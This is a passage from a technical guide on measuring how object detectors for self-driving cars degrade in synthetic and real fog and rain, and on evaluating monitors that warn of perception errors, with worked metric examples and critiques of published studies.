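| 0.10 | 6.6 | 8.3% | 36.5 | 70.9% |
| 0.11 | 4.7 | 4.2% | 31.4 | 65.3% |
| 0.12 | 3.8 | 2.6% | 24.3 | 53.6% |
| 0.13 | 2.9 | 1.6% | 16.5 | 39.9% |
| 0.14 | 2.2 | 1.0% | 9.3 | 25.1% |

The clear-trained detector lost 96% of its mAP between clear air and the thickest fog, with about 70% of that loss occurring by the third level. Training on fog raised the score at every fog level, by as much as 32 points at 0.09, but lowered it by 5.2 points in clear air, about 9% of the original score. It also roughly doubled the fog value at which recall fell to half its clear-air value, from 0.066 to 0.126. The fog-trained detector's score was still falling by more than 7 points per step at the thickest level, so measuring its full curve would require thicker fog.

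The steepest measured part of the curve is between fog values of 0.05 and 0.07, although the study places the steepest drop at the onset of fog. The clear-trained detector lost 19.4 points between clear air and the first fog level, 0.05, but that step is five times as wide as the others. For each increase of 0.01 in the fog value, the detector lost about 4 points over that first step and more than 9 between 0.05 and 0.06. There are no levels between clear air and 0.05, so the detector might have held steady for part of that range and then dropped sharply.

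Among the drones the detector still found, the average IoU stayed near 0.75 at every level, and the researchers concluded that fog makes detections disappear rather than move. The steady average is weaker evidence than it seems, because it included only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. A badly displaced box would have counted as a false detection instead, and precision, the share of boxes that are right, fell from 97% to 9%.

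The spread in the study's results, at most about 4 percentage points for recall, reflects only differences between training runs, not how much the results would change with other videos. If results within each video had a correlation of 0.5, the 91 videos would provide about as much information as 180 independent drones, and a recall of 38% would have a margin of error of about 7 points from the choice of videos alone.

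### Why the drone study's fog values are not metres

The drone videos do not include the distances that the fog formula needs, so the researchers used a substitute based on the position of each pixel:

$$d = \sqrt{\text{longer side of the image}} - 0.04\,\rho$$

where ρ is the number of pixels from the centre. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, the centre gets a "distance" of 43.8 and the left and right edges get 5.4. At the lightest level, a drone in the centre keeps 11% of its contrast and one at the edge keeps 76%, however far away either of them is. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels before adding the fog would raise the central figure to 28% without any change in β.

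Dividing 3 by a β of 0.05 gives a visibility of 60 metres, but this is right only for a drone 43.8 metres away in the centre of the picture. The same loss of contrast corresponds to a visibility of about 274 metres if the drone is 200 metres away, and 68 metres if it is 50 metres away. One fog value therefore covers a wide range of real visibilities, and nobody can recover them without knowing the distances.

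The researchers call their formula a heuristic, not a map of depth. Across 280,067 labelled drones, distance from the centre explained less than 1% of the variation in apparent size. Drones appear near the centre because the operators keep the camera pointed at them. As a check, the researchers spread fog of the same average depth evenly over the picture. The detector trained on clear images then scored 49.2 at the lightest level and 11.4 at the thickest. Fog density therefore explains most of the collapse, but much of the sharp initial loss came from putting the thickest fog where the drones were.

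The comparison between the two detectors still holds, since both received the same pictures. The comparison between small and large drones is harder to use. Detection did not fall more for small drones than for large ones, but the formula gave distant drones no extra fog, and extra fog is the main reason to expect them to disappear first. A tester could get more from the data by plotting detection against the share of contrast left at each drone's position.

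### Measuring a reliable distance

A tester can also hold the weather constant and ask how far away the model can reliably detect an object. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for this in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, a CVPR paper. They multiply each box's IoU by its confidence score to get a quality value between 0 and 1. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the greatest distance at which the probability of exceeding a chosen quality value is still above a chosen level.

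To calculate it, they fit a smooth curve to quality against distance and look for distances where the scatter around the curve changes. They assume the scatter is normally distributed, with a constant spread within each segment. They also average the PCD over many combinations of the two thresholds and call the result aPCD.

The recordings come from the rain track at the Virginia Smart Roads. Jiang and colleagues drove towards a red saloon car and a pedestrian dummy and labelled 1,231 images at distances from about 4 to 250 metres. They ran existing detectors without further training. These are the average distances for the car, in metres:

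| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

The best and worst detectors on a clear day swapped ranks on a rainy night. A manufacturer that tested only in good weather would have chosen the worst detector for night driving in rain. The recordings do not include a dry night, so they do not show how much of the change came from rain and how much from darkness. The results also cannot be plotted against rain rate, because the paper gives the rate as 64 millimetres per hour and its supplement gives 20 and 40.

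The PCD is in metres, so it is easier to compare with a braking distance than a score is, but a low probability threshold can hide erratic detection. If quality is normally distributed, scatter has no effect at a threshold of 50%, because only the average has to exceed the quality limit. Below 50%, scatter can lengthen the PCD. Suppose the average quality is 0.2 and the limit is 0.3. A steady detector with a standard deviation of 0.05 exceeds the limit 2% of the time, while an erratic one with a standard deviation of 0.25 exceeds it 34% of the time, so only the erratic one passes a 30% threshold. Jiang and colleagues suggest low thresholds for emergency braking, where early detection matters most, but a tester who wants reliability should set the threshold at about 90%.

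The definition also takes the farthest distance at which the detector passes, even if it fails at some nearer distance. It is safer to use the distance to the first failure, working outwards from the car. Because the quality value includes the confidence score, a detector with accurate boxes but low confidence scores can get a shorter distance than an overconfident one.

### Camera and lidar at 75, 50 and 30 metres

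*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* measured pedestrian detection on the same 1,497 KITTI test scenes in clear air and in synthetic fog at three visibilities. The method combines a camera detector and a lidar detector, both trained without fog. For each detection, it estimates how much more often each detector's score occurs on a real pedestrian than on an empty patch, then multiplies the two ratios. A ratio of 4 from the camera and 3 from the lidar gives 12, which is stronger evidence than either alone. The adaptive version adds a small network that uses the image around the detection to correct both ratios for the conditions.

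The scores are average precision (AP) for pedestrians, from 0 to 100:

| Visibility | Lidar alone | Camera alone | Simple fusion | Adaptive fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 45 | 43 | 59 | 61 |
| 75 m | 33 | 41 | 52 | 57 |
| 50 m | 29 | 39 | 48 | 55 |
| 30 m | 20 | 37 | 43 | 50 |
| All combined | 31 | 40 | 49 | 56 |

Lidar lost more than half its score and the camera only about a seventh, which fits the fact that a lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice. Simple fusion lost 16 points and adaptive fusion lost 11. The paper describes the adaptive result as a consistent 56 across fog levels, but 56 is the combined figure, and the score fell by those 11 points between clear air and 30 metres.

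The adaptive network trained on the same three visibilities that the test used. Its scores at 60 metres, or in fog from another program, might be lower. Lidar had already lost 12 points at 75 metres, and the test has no level between 75 metres and clear air, so it does not show at what visibility the loss began.

### What average precision hides

AP summarises a detector's precision and recall over all possible confidence thresholds, but a car uses only one. Two detectors with the same AP can miss very different numbers of vans at that threshold, so AP can't show how many objects a detector missed, as recall does. In the drone study, the first level of fog cut the clear-trained detector's mAP by 34% but its recall by 19%.

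An average over classes can also hide opposite trends. When *FogDrive* trained and tested a separate detector at each fog level, the score for cars rose slightly from light to dense fog, from 84.9 to 86.7, while the score for trucks fell from 52.2 to 40.0. The overall score was highest in moderate fog. These scores come from three different detectors, so they do not form a degradation curve for any of them.

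AP also has the practical drawback that it is calculated over a whole set of images, while a logistic detection curve needs a hit or miss for each object. Testers can still report AP for comparison with other studies, but the main curves should show recall at the threshold the car uses, by class and distance, with the number of false boxes beside them.

### Searching for failing sequences

A sweep along a physical scale gives a good estimate of how often a detector fails in single frames, but it can miss failures that build up over time in the tracker or in the software that predicts where other vehicles will go. These failures depend on which lidar points disappear and when, and a few random versions of each scene cover very few of the possible sequences.

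Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, searched for such sequences in simulated rain. They took 123 clear scenes of 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, and tested a lidar detector, a tracker and a prediction module together. At each time step, the search program chose a random version of the rain, ran the software and learned which choices led to failure. The search was weighted towards versions that were more likely under the rain model. A failure meant losing a vehicle's track, placing the vehicle more than 2 metres from its true position, or predicting its future position with an error of more than 15 metres. They did not count failures that also occurred without rain.

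The search found a failure in 51.2% of the scenes at rain rates of 20 to 40 millimetres per hour, while random choices found one in 25.1% with the same number of attempts. At 5 to 15 millimetres per hour, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. The search took an average of 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60 for random choices.

In one scene, the car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left started driving straight ahead. The rain made that vehicle appear to turn into the car's lane, which could have caused needless braking. In a simpler experiment without rain, removing 15 lidar points from a turning vehicle at a single moment was enough to reverse its apparent direction. A test that removed points evenly over time would probably miss this error.

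These percentages are the share of scenes in which the program found at least one failing sequence in up to 2,000 attempts. A scene counts even if almost all rain of that intensity would be harmless, so the percentages are not failure rates on the road, and a search result cannot be a point on a degradation curve. The search is most useful where the curve looks safe, for example at a visibility where the detector finds 99% of vans, because random testing will produce few failures there for engineers to study.

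## Measuring how many errors come with a warning

A degradation curve shows how often a model is wrong at each visibility, but not whether anyone receives a warning. To find out, the tester must count errors and warnings case by case. In the examples below, each case is one camera frame containing one van. In scenes with more vehicles, the tester can treat each vehicle as a case, but a warning about the whole frame then counts for every vehicle in it.

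### Silent failures, missed errors and false alarms

Suppose a test has N frames and the output is wrong in E of them. A warning comes with W of the wrong outputs and with F of the right ones. Three measures follow from these counts:

$$\text{silent failure rate} = \frac{E-W}{N}$$

$$\text{share of errors missed by the warning} = \frac{E-W}{E}$$

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{F}{N-E}$$

The silent failure rate, the share of errors missed, and the false alarm rate can each look good in a bad system. The silent failure rate is low if the model rarely makes mistakes, but also if the system warns all the time. The share of errors missed doesn't measure how many errors the model makes. The false alarm rate is zero in a system that never warns. A tester should therefore report all three at every visibility level.

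### Fixing the threshold in clear air

Most monitors calculate a warning score for each frame and give a warning when the score passes a threshold. A confidence score works in the same way once the tester turns it round, so that low confidence gives a high warning score. Any monitor can catch more errors if its threshold is lower, so the tester has to fix the threshold before measuring anything in fog:

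1. Set aside clear-air recordings that nobody used to train the model or the monitor, and keep them out of the test.
2. Run the system on these recordings and keep the frames with right outputs.
3. Choose a false alarm rate, such as 5%, and set the threshold so that 5% of those frames exceed it.
4. Leave the threshold unchanged at every visibility.
5. Run the same test scenes at each visibility and record the output and the warning for every frame.
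6. Plot the error rate, the share of frames with a warning and the silent failure rate against visibility on one chart, and add the false alarm rate.

The tester knows the visibility in each frame, but the car usually lacks this information. Choosing a new threshold for each fog level would therefore produce results that the car could not match. If the car has a visibility sensor and uses it to adjust the threshold, the adjustment rule is part of the system, and the tester should keep that rule fixed instead of the threshold.

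Setting the threshold requires many clear-air recordings. With only 200 frames, a 5% threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true false alarm rate could easily be 3% or 8%. The rate also has to suit the camera's frame rate. At ten frames per second, 5% means a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a real product would need a much lower rate or would have to wait for several suspicious frames before giving a warning.

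### An example with its worst point in moderate fog

In this invented test, the tester has 1,000 frames at each of three levels and has set the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5% in clear air.

| | Clear air | 100 m visibility | 50 m visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 150 | 500 |
| Errors with a warning | 10 | 60 | 450 |
| Silent failures | 10 (1%) | 90 (9%) | 50 (5%) |
| Share of errors missed by the warning | 50% | 60% | 10% |
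| False alarms | 49 (5%) | 85 (10%) | 400 (80%) |
| Share of frames without a warning that are wrong | 1% | 11% | 33% |

The silent failure rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the monitor misses. Testing only in clear air and in dense fog, with 50 metres of visibility, would give rates of 1% and 5% and miss the 9% rate at 100 metres. At 100 metres, the model already makes many more mistakes than in clear air, but the monitor is no better at catching them. At 50 metres, the model is wrong half the time, but the picture is so poor that the monitor catches nine errors in ten. The true peak could be at 80 or 130 metres, so the tester should add visibility levels on both sides of 100 metres.

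The fall from 9% to 5% does not mean the system is safer in dense fog. At 50 metres it warns in 850 of the 1,000 frames, and 50 of the other 150 outputs are wrong. A driver who relied on the system whenever it gave no warning would get a wrong output a third of the time.

A simpler monitor could warn in every foggy frame. It would remove all 140 silent failures at the two fog levels, but it would raise 1,350 false alarms there, compared with 485 from the monitor in the table. A constant warning may be what the maker wants if it has declared the car unfit for fog this thick, but it would be useless if the car is supposed to drive at 100 metres' visibility.

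If the frames are independent, the 9% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If they come from 50 scenes of 20 frames, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same scene, the margin is about 6 points, and the peak could be due to chance. The tester can resample whole scenes, as for the degradation curve, to see whether the peak persists.

A test that finds no silent failures should also report an upper limit on their rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so the test can't rule out rates below that. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no silent failures. The share of errors missed is even harder to estimate in clear air, because the precision depends on the number of errors, not the number of frames, and there were only 20 errors. Even if the system warned of all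 20, by the same calculation it could still miss up to 14% of such errors in the long run.

### Calibration error

Research papers mostly report measures that need no warning threshold. One is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the confidence scores and the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in score group b, acc_b is the share of them that are correct, and conf_b is their average score. *Beyond Accuracy*, the August 2026 study of satellite-image models, uses 15 groups. It also reports the average score minus the share of correct answers, which is positive when a model is overconfident.

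A low calibration error does not guarantee useful warnings. If a classifier is right 85% of the time and gives every answer a score of 85%, its calibration error is zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A high calibration error does not rule out useful warnings either. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) describes two simulated models that gave the same answers. One was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.02. The other had the same scores compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1, which raised its ECE to 0.45. Both were equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones because the order of the scores was the same, although they would need different thresholds.

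For detectors, calibration error also leaves out missed vans, which have no score.

### AUROC for errors

AUROC for errors measures the order of the scores directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{right}})$$

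A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means some threshold separates all errors from all correct outputs. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models, and both scored 0.82.

The measure leaves out how often the model is wrong. Suppose one model makes 50 errors in 1,000 frames and its monitor catches 25 of them. Another model makes 300 errors in the same number of frames, most of them so obvious that its monitor catches 250. The second monitor catches a much larger share of the errors and could easily have the higher AUROC, but its model fails silently 50 times instead of 25.

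Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found a real case of this. ConfidNet, a small network trained to estimate confidence, had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and it did better on both datasets when scored on a measure that combines accuracy with confidence ranking.

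AUROC can also mislead when a tester pools several fog levels. Suppose a monitor measures only the fog and gives every frame at the same visibility the same score. Its scores don't separate right outputs from wrong ones within a fog level, so its AUROC at each level is 0.5. Its AUROC over all 3,000 frames in the invented test is 0.81, because most of the errors occur in dense fog. Testers should therefore calculate AUROC separately at each visibility.

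### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of frames in which the system gives no warning, and selective risk is the share of those frames that are wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the general formula, which for simple counts becomes

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{N-W-F}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E-W}{N-W-F}$$

At 100 metres' visibility in the example, coverage is 85.5% and selective risk is 10.5%. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, with a good monitor, selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

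The area under this curve (AURC) sums it up in one number. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of warning scores for image classifiers, calculates it by accepting the frames one at a time, starting with the lowest warning score, and averaging the risk after each step:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

R_k is the share of errors among the first k frames. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure because it falls both when the model makes fewer errors and when the monitor ranks them better. Bernhardt and colleagues had avoided it because a more accurate model can make an ordinary monitor look good. AUROC is fairer for comparing several monitors on one unchanged model, while a buyer choosing a whole system needs a measure that includes the model's errors, such as AURC.

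AURC also gives too much weight to errors with very low warning scores, a problem that *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) set out to correct. Suppose ten frames include a single error. If the error has the lowest warning score, AURC is 0.29. If it has the second lowest, AURC is 0.19, a third less, although the monitor has hardly improved. The drop is this large because an error in the lowest-scoring frame counts as a risk of 100% when only that frame is accepted.

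The proposed replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all frames, so the two results are 0.10 and 0.09. It is the silent failure rate averaged over every level of coverage, and it follows from AUROC and the model's accuracy, acc:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

A model that is right 85% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.8, scores 0.037 on the new measure. A model that is right half the time scores 0.15, about four times as high, even with a better AUROC of 0.9. Researchers have begun to report the new measure beside the old one, as in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026).

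Both areas average over thresholds that no car would use, including some that would trigger a warning in most clear-air frames. They can help a developer choose between monitors, but the final test should measure the silent failure rate at the threshold the product uses.

### Where warnings can come from

| Source | What triggers a warning | Where it stays silent | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
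| Confidence score | A low score on an output | Missed objects and confident mistakes | A distant van that the model has found correctly |
| Disagreement among models | Different outputs from the same picture | Errors that all the models share | One weak model |
| Distance from clean training features | Unusual values inside the network | Errors in ordinary-looking pictures | Haze that does not affect the output |
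| Sensor health check | Missing data, a blocked lens or a fault | Fog in front of a working sensor | Dirt over an unimportant part of the picture |
| Disagreement between sensors | An object that only one sensor finds | Objects that all the sensors miss | A radar echo from a bridge |

### Confidence scores

Ordinary softmax confidence scores require no extra computation, and more elaborate methods have had trouble beating them. Much of the early evidence comes from medical imaging, where a hospital can send doubtful cases to a doctor. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine ways of scoring confidence on six medical imaging datasets, with no deliberate shift between training and test data. None consistently beat the softmax score.

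Jaeger and colleagues then compared methods from several research fields on damaged images, unseen subtypes and entirely new classes. Softmax scores, with or without dropout, were the best or close to the best on every kind of shift except new classes. They also found that computers round very high scores to exactly 1, so those scores can no longer be ranked. For one classifier on CIFAR-10, storing scores with 64 bits instead of the usual 32 raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. A tester who saves only rounded scores could therefore underrate a monitor.

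Bungert and colleagues applied the same approach to chest X-rays, skin photographs, microscope images and lung scans in 2023, and concluded that none of their nine scores could reliably prevent silent failures. On the skin photographs, the softmax score had an AURC of 0.5% without a shift and 0.9% with blur, noise and other damage, but 49% on types of lesion that were missing from training. A good result on damaged images therefore did not predict a good result on unfamiliar types of lesion. On chest X-rays, dropout made the results worse when the researchers darkened the images and better when they brightened them.

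*Beyond Accuracy* tested 16 pretrained image networks, each with a simple classifier trained on top, on four sets of satellite and aerial images with increasing levels of simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Nearly all the models became more overconfident as the simulated damage increased.

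The researchers then discarded the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. On clean images this improved accuracy among the rest, but the gain shrank towards zero as the damage increased. Part of that decline is arithmetic, because when only 15% of the answers are right, discarding 10% can raise accuracy to 16.7% at most, even if every discarded answer is wrong.

Their other measure, excess AURC, is more informative. It is the model's AURC minus the best AURC that a model with the same number of errors could achieve. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth. For a model with the average accuracy at each level, scores in random order would give an excess AURC of about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 respectively. The confidence scores therefore probably still helped distinguish errors from correct predictions in heavy cloud, but much less than on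 clean images.

Changing how the models calculated confidence gave mixed results. Averaging five classifiers reduced calibration error somewhat at the third level of cloud but increased it at the fifth for one network, Prithvi. A Gaussian-process classifier, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved overconfidence under severe cloud but tripled calibration error on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The 16 models' ranking by calibration error on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking at the third level of cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07).

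### Disagreement among models

Different models may give different answers when a picture is hard to read, so a large spread can serve as a warning. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, from the US standards institute NIST, measured this spread for five detectors as a car approached a stop sign. The researchers simulated 972 scenarios, using three settings each for cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles, and four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 scenarios had harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including altered signs. At each distance, they calculated the average and standard deviation of the five detectors' scores for the sign.

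The spread was often large when the detectors performed poorly. In a real drive at 10 miles per hour, with a person partly hiding the sign, the average score fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was roughly 10 metres away, and the spread widened sharply at the same time. A monitor could have used the wider spread as a warning.

A second drive, at 25 miles per hour, shows where this method fails. The average score stayed close to zero from 39 metres away until the car reached its stopping distance of about 19 metres. The spread was also close to zero, because all five detectors had missed the stop sign. The researchers describe a low average with a small spread as a critical indication of failure. They knew the stop sign was there, but a car would get the same two numbers on any road without one, so it could not treat them as a warning.

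Two choices in the study may have made shared misses more likely. All five detectors were trained on the COCO photo collection, so they may share weak spots. The researchers also set every score below 0.20 to zero. If all five detectors gave the half-hidden sign a score of 0.15, that evidence would be lost before the comparison. Using models with different training data and keeping the low scores might help, though it would also produce more false alarms.

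The study did not set a warning threshold on the spread or count false alarms, so readers cannot calculate a silent failure rate from its results. The simulator set fog as a percentage, not as a visibility in metres.

### Distance from clean training images

Instead of the detector's answers, a monitor can check the network's features, which are the values the network computes internally from a picture. It gives a warning if the features are far from those of clean training pictures. Unlike a monitor based on confidence scores, it can do this even when the detector has found nothing.

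Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, trained a small additional network to make this comparison, leaving the detector unchanged. The network combines features from several layers of the detector into a short list of numbers. During training, the researchers taught it to give similar lists to different photographs damaged in the same way, and to give different lists to photographs damaged in different ways. The lists therefore depend mainly on the damage and much less on what the picture shows. The average list for clean photographs serves as the reference, and the warning score is one minus the cosine similarity between a new picture's list and that reference.

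They tested the method on COCO photographs with a mixture of artificial damage at five levels. The kinds of damage differed from those used in training. The table gives the AUROC for telling damaged photographs from clean ones.

| Warning score | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (best version tested) | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance between features | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
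| Features of an image-quality network | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| New method | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The new method was also the best at the levels in between. Without further training, it scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on damaged images from the KITTI driving recordings. It was less reliable in real weather, where it scored between 0.64 and 0.97. In dense fog from the Seeing Through Fog recordings, it scored 0.77, or 0.82 when its training included artificial weather.

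A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many damaged pictures. If the scores of clean and damaged pictures follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of clean pictures catches about 85% of damaged ones at an AUROC of 0.97, but only about half at 0.89 and a third at 0.82. Based on these rough figures, the monitor would probably often miss light damage and real fog.

More importantly, this AUROC measures how well the score separates clean pictures from damaged ones, not right outputs from wrong ones. Becker and colleagues state that their score does not estimate whether the detector is correct. A warning on a slightly blurred picture in which the detector finds every vehicle counts as a success under this AUROC, but as a false alarm in a silent-failure test. If the detector misses a van in a clear picture and the monitor gives no warning, the AUROC does not count that against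 the monitor.

The ranking of methods can reverse when the question changes. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures, allowing for their normal spread. In Becker and colleagues' test, it beat confidence at the lower levels of damage. Jaeger and colleagues had used the same kind of distance to find a classifier's wrong answers. On damaged CIFAR-10 images its AURC was 0.016, worse than the softmax score's 0.010, though it did better than softmax on some sets with entirely new classes. The two studies also used different models and images, but their results fit the earlier point that an unusual picture does not always lead to a wrong output.

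*Beyond Accuracy* suggests features as a better basis for warnings than confidence. But in its tests, the features of networks pretrained on satellite images changed least when the images were damaged, and these networks made confident errors more often than networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. A monitor that relies on changes in features might therefore work worst on the networks that make the most confident errors. The study did not build such a monitor, and one network pretrained on satellite images, Panopticon, was an exception, with stable features and the fewest confident errors.

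The tester can settle this for a particular car by applying the procedure above to a monitor like Becker and colleagues'. They already recommend setting the threshold on clean images for a chosen false alarm rate and then keeping it fixed, although a new camera may require a new threshold. The remaining step is to match each warning with the detector's output for the same frame.

### Sensor checks and disagreement between sensors

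A sensor health check looks for equipment faults. It can check that new frames keep arriving, that the exposure and temperature are normal, and that no part of the picture stays the same while the car is moving. These checks can catch a dead camera or a lens covered in mud, but not fog in front of a working sensor or a good picture that the perception model has misread.

For lidar, a check could count the pulses that return from beyond a certain distance, since fog shortens the range. An empty field also returns few pulses, so the check would have to compare the count with the number expected from a map or camera image.

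Comparing two sensors can reveal an error without a confidence score. If the camera's detector reports an empty lane and the radar has an echo 60 metres ahead, at least one of them is wrong, and the system can warn the planner without knowing which. This works best when the sensors fail in different conditions. In fog, a camera and a lidar may both miss a dark van, so comparing them produces no warning. Pairing the camera with radar works better, but many systems ignore radar echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signs, which can also filter out a stopped van.

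The comparison also needs separate outputs. A fusion detector produces only one list, so the maker would have to run at least one more detector on a single sensor. Testing this kind of warning requires data in which the same fog affects every sensor, as in FogDrive, because adding fog only to the camera images would create disagreements that real fog would not.

A system can combine several monitors and warn whenever any of them does. If two monitors each have a false alarm rate of 5% and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is almost 10%. If each misses 60% of errors independently, together they miss 36%. In fog, monitors that use the same camera will often miss the same errors, so the improvement is likely to be smaller. The tester should set the thresholds for the combination as a whole and compare the combination with the best single monitor at the same false alarm rate.

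## Checking the curve against real conditions

After plotting errors and warnings in synthetic fog, a tester still has to find out whether the curves hold on a real road. *FogDrive* advises checking any result from its dataset against real measurements before relying on it. The right check depends on which claim the curve has to support.

| Claim | Example | What to compare in real fog |
|---|---|---|
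| Ranking | Model A is more robust than model B | The order of several models |
| Level | The model finds 89% of vans at 100 metres' visibility | The share it finds at that measured visibility |
| Breakdown | The model starts missing half the vans at 60 metres | The visibility at which detection falls to half |
| Warnings | The system warns of 40% of its errors at 100 metres | Errors and warnings, matched frame by frame |

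Each claim needs its own evidence. If three detectors find 90%, 80% and 70% of vans in synthetic fog but 60%, 50% and 40% in real fog of the same visibility, the synthetic test ranks them correctly but overstates every detection rate by 30 points. The synthetic rates could also be roughly right in thin and very dense fog but show detection breaking down at the wrong visibility in between. Detection counts don't record warnings, so claims about warnings need separate data.

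### Rankings of segmentation models

The most direct comparison of synthetic and real weather is *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025). It tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, the part of a network that extracts features. The synthetic test applied the 15 ImageNet-C distortions to Cityscapes images at severity level 3. The real test used ACDC, which has photographs of similar streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The score was the overlap between predicted and true pixels, averaged over classes.

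They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if the models lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty, treating the 26 models as an independent sample. Many of the models share an architecture, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
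|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | -0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | -0.13 to 0.60 |

The overall figure supports using synthetic distortions to sort segmentation models roughly by average robustness, but Agnihotri and colleagues go further and conclude that the distortions are a reliable substitute for real conditions. That conclusion doesn't hold for fog, where the synthetic scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the real ones (0.349 squared). Even the frost distortion, which lays a picture of frost over the image, had a higher correlation with real fog, although the intervals overlap. The poor match for night is unsurprising because ImageNet-C's brightness distortion makes pictures lighter.

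ImageNet-C's fog does not depend on the distance to each object, so the low correlation is a reason to distrust that particular fog. Fog calculated from measured distances might correlate better, but the study did not test any.

Even a correlation of 1 would support only the ranking of the models. If every real score equals a + b times the synthetic score, the correlation is 1 for any a and any positive b, however far apart the real and synthetic scores are. Testing at one severity level also gives only one point per model, so there is no breakdown to compare. The researchers did not record warnings, and a model could keep its place in the ranking while its confidence scores became useless.

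Part of the correlation may also come from overall model quality rather than weather. A larger or better-trained model usually scores higher on every set of pictures, so models' scores on any two sets tend to rise together. To find out what the synthetic weather adds, a tester has to check whether scores on it predict scores in real conditions better than scores on ordinary clear images do. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) set out to make this comparison, using images from generative models.

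*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same university group, reports the same comparison between Cityscapes-trained models and ACDC and refers readers to the study by Agnihotri and colleagues for the details. The two papers therefore count as one result, not as independent support for each other. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* treats the weak correlations for fog and brightness as further support for synthetic tests, while Agnihotri and colleagues treat them as failures, which is the better interpretation. The benchmark's 61 object detectors were tested only on synthetically damaged images, so it offers no comparison with real weather for detection.

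### Large reversals despite a high correlation

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 23 vision-language models on driving videos with synthetic and real rain, snow, darkness and fog. The models answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether the car had stopped for a red light. Some pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on real conditions. Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) beat Cosmos-Reason2 (32 billion) by 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points in the four synthetic conditions but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the real ones. Among the smaller models, MiniCPM-V 4.5 was half a point ahead of the 8-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2 in synthetic fog but 12 points behind it in real fog.

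The overall order of the models was nevertheless similar in synthetic and real fog. The correlation between the two across the 23 models, calculated from the published scores, is 0.87. The synthetic test would have worked well for discarding the weakest models, but a buyer using it to choose between two good ones could easily have picked the wrong one.

On average, the models answered 64% of the questions correctly in synthetic fog and 80% in real fog. Every model did better in real fog.

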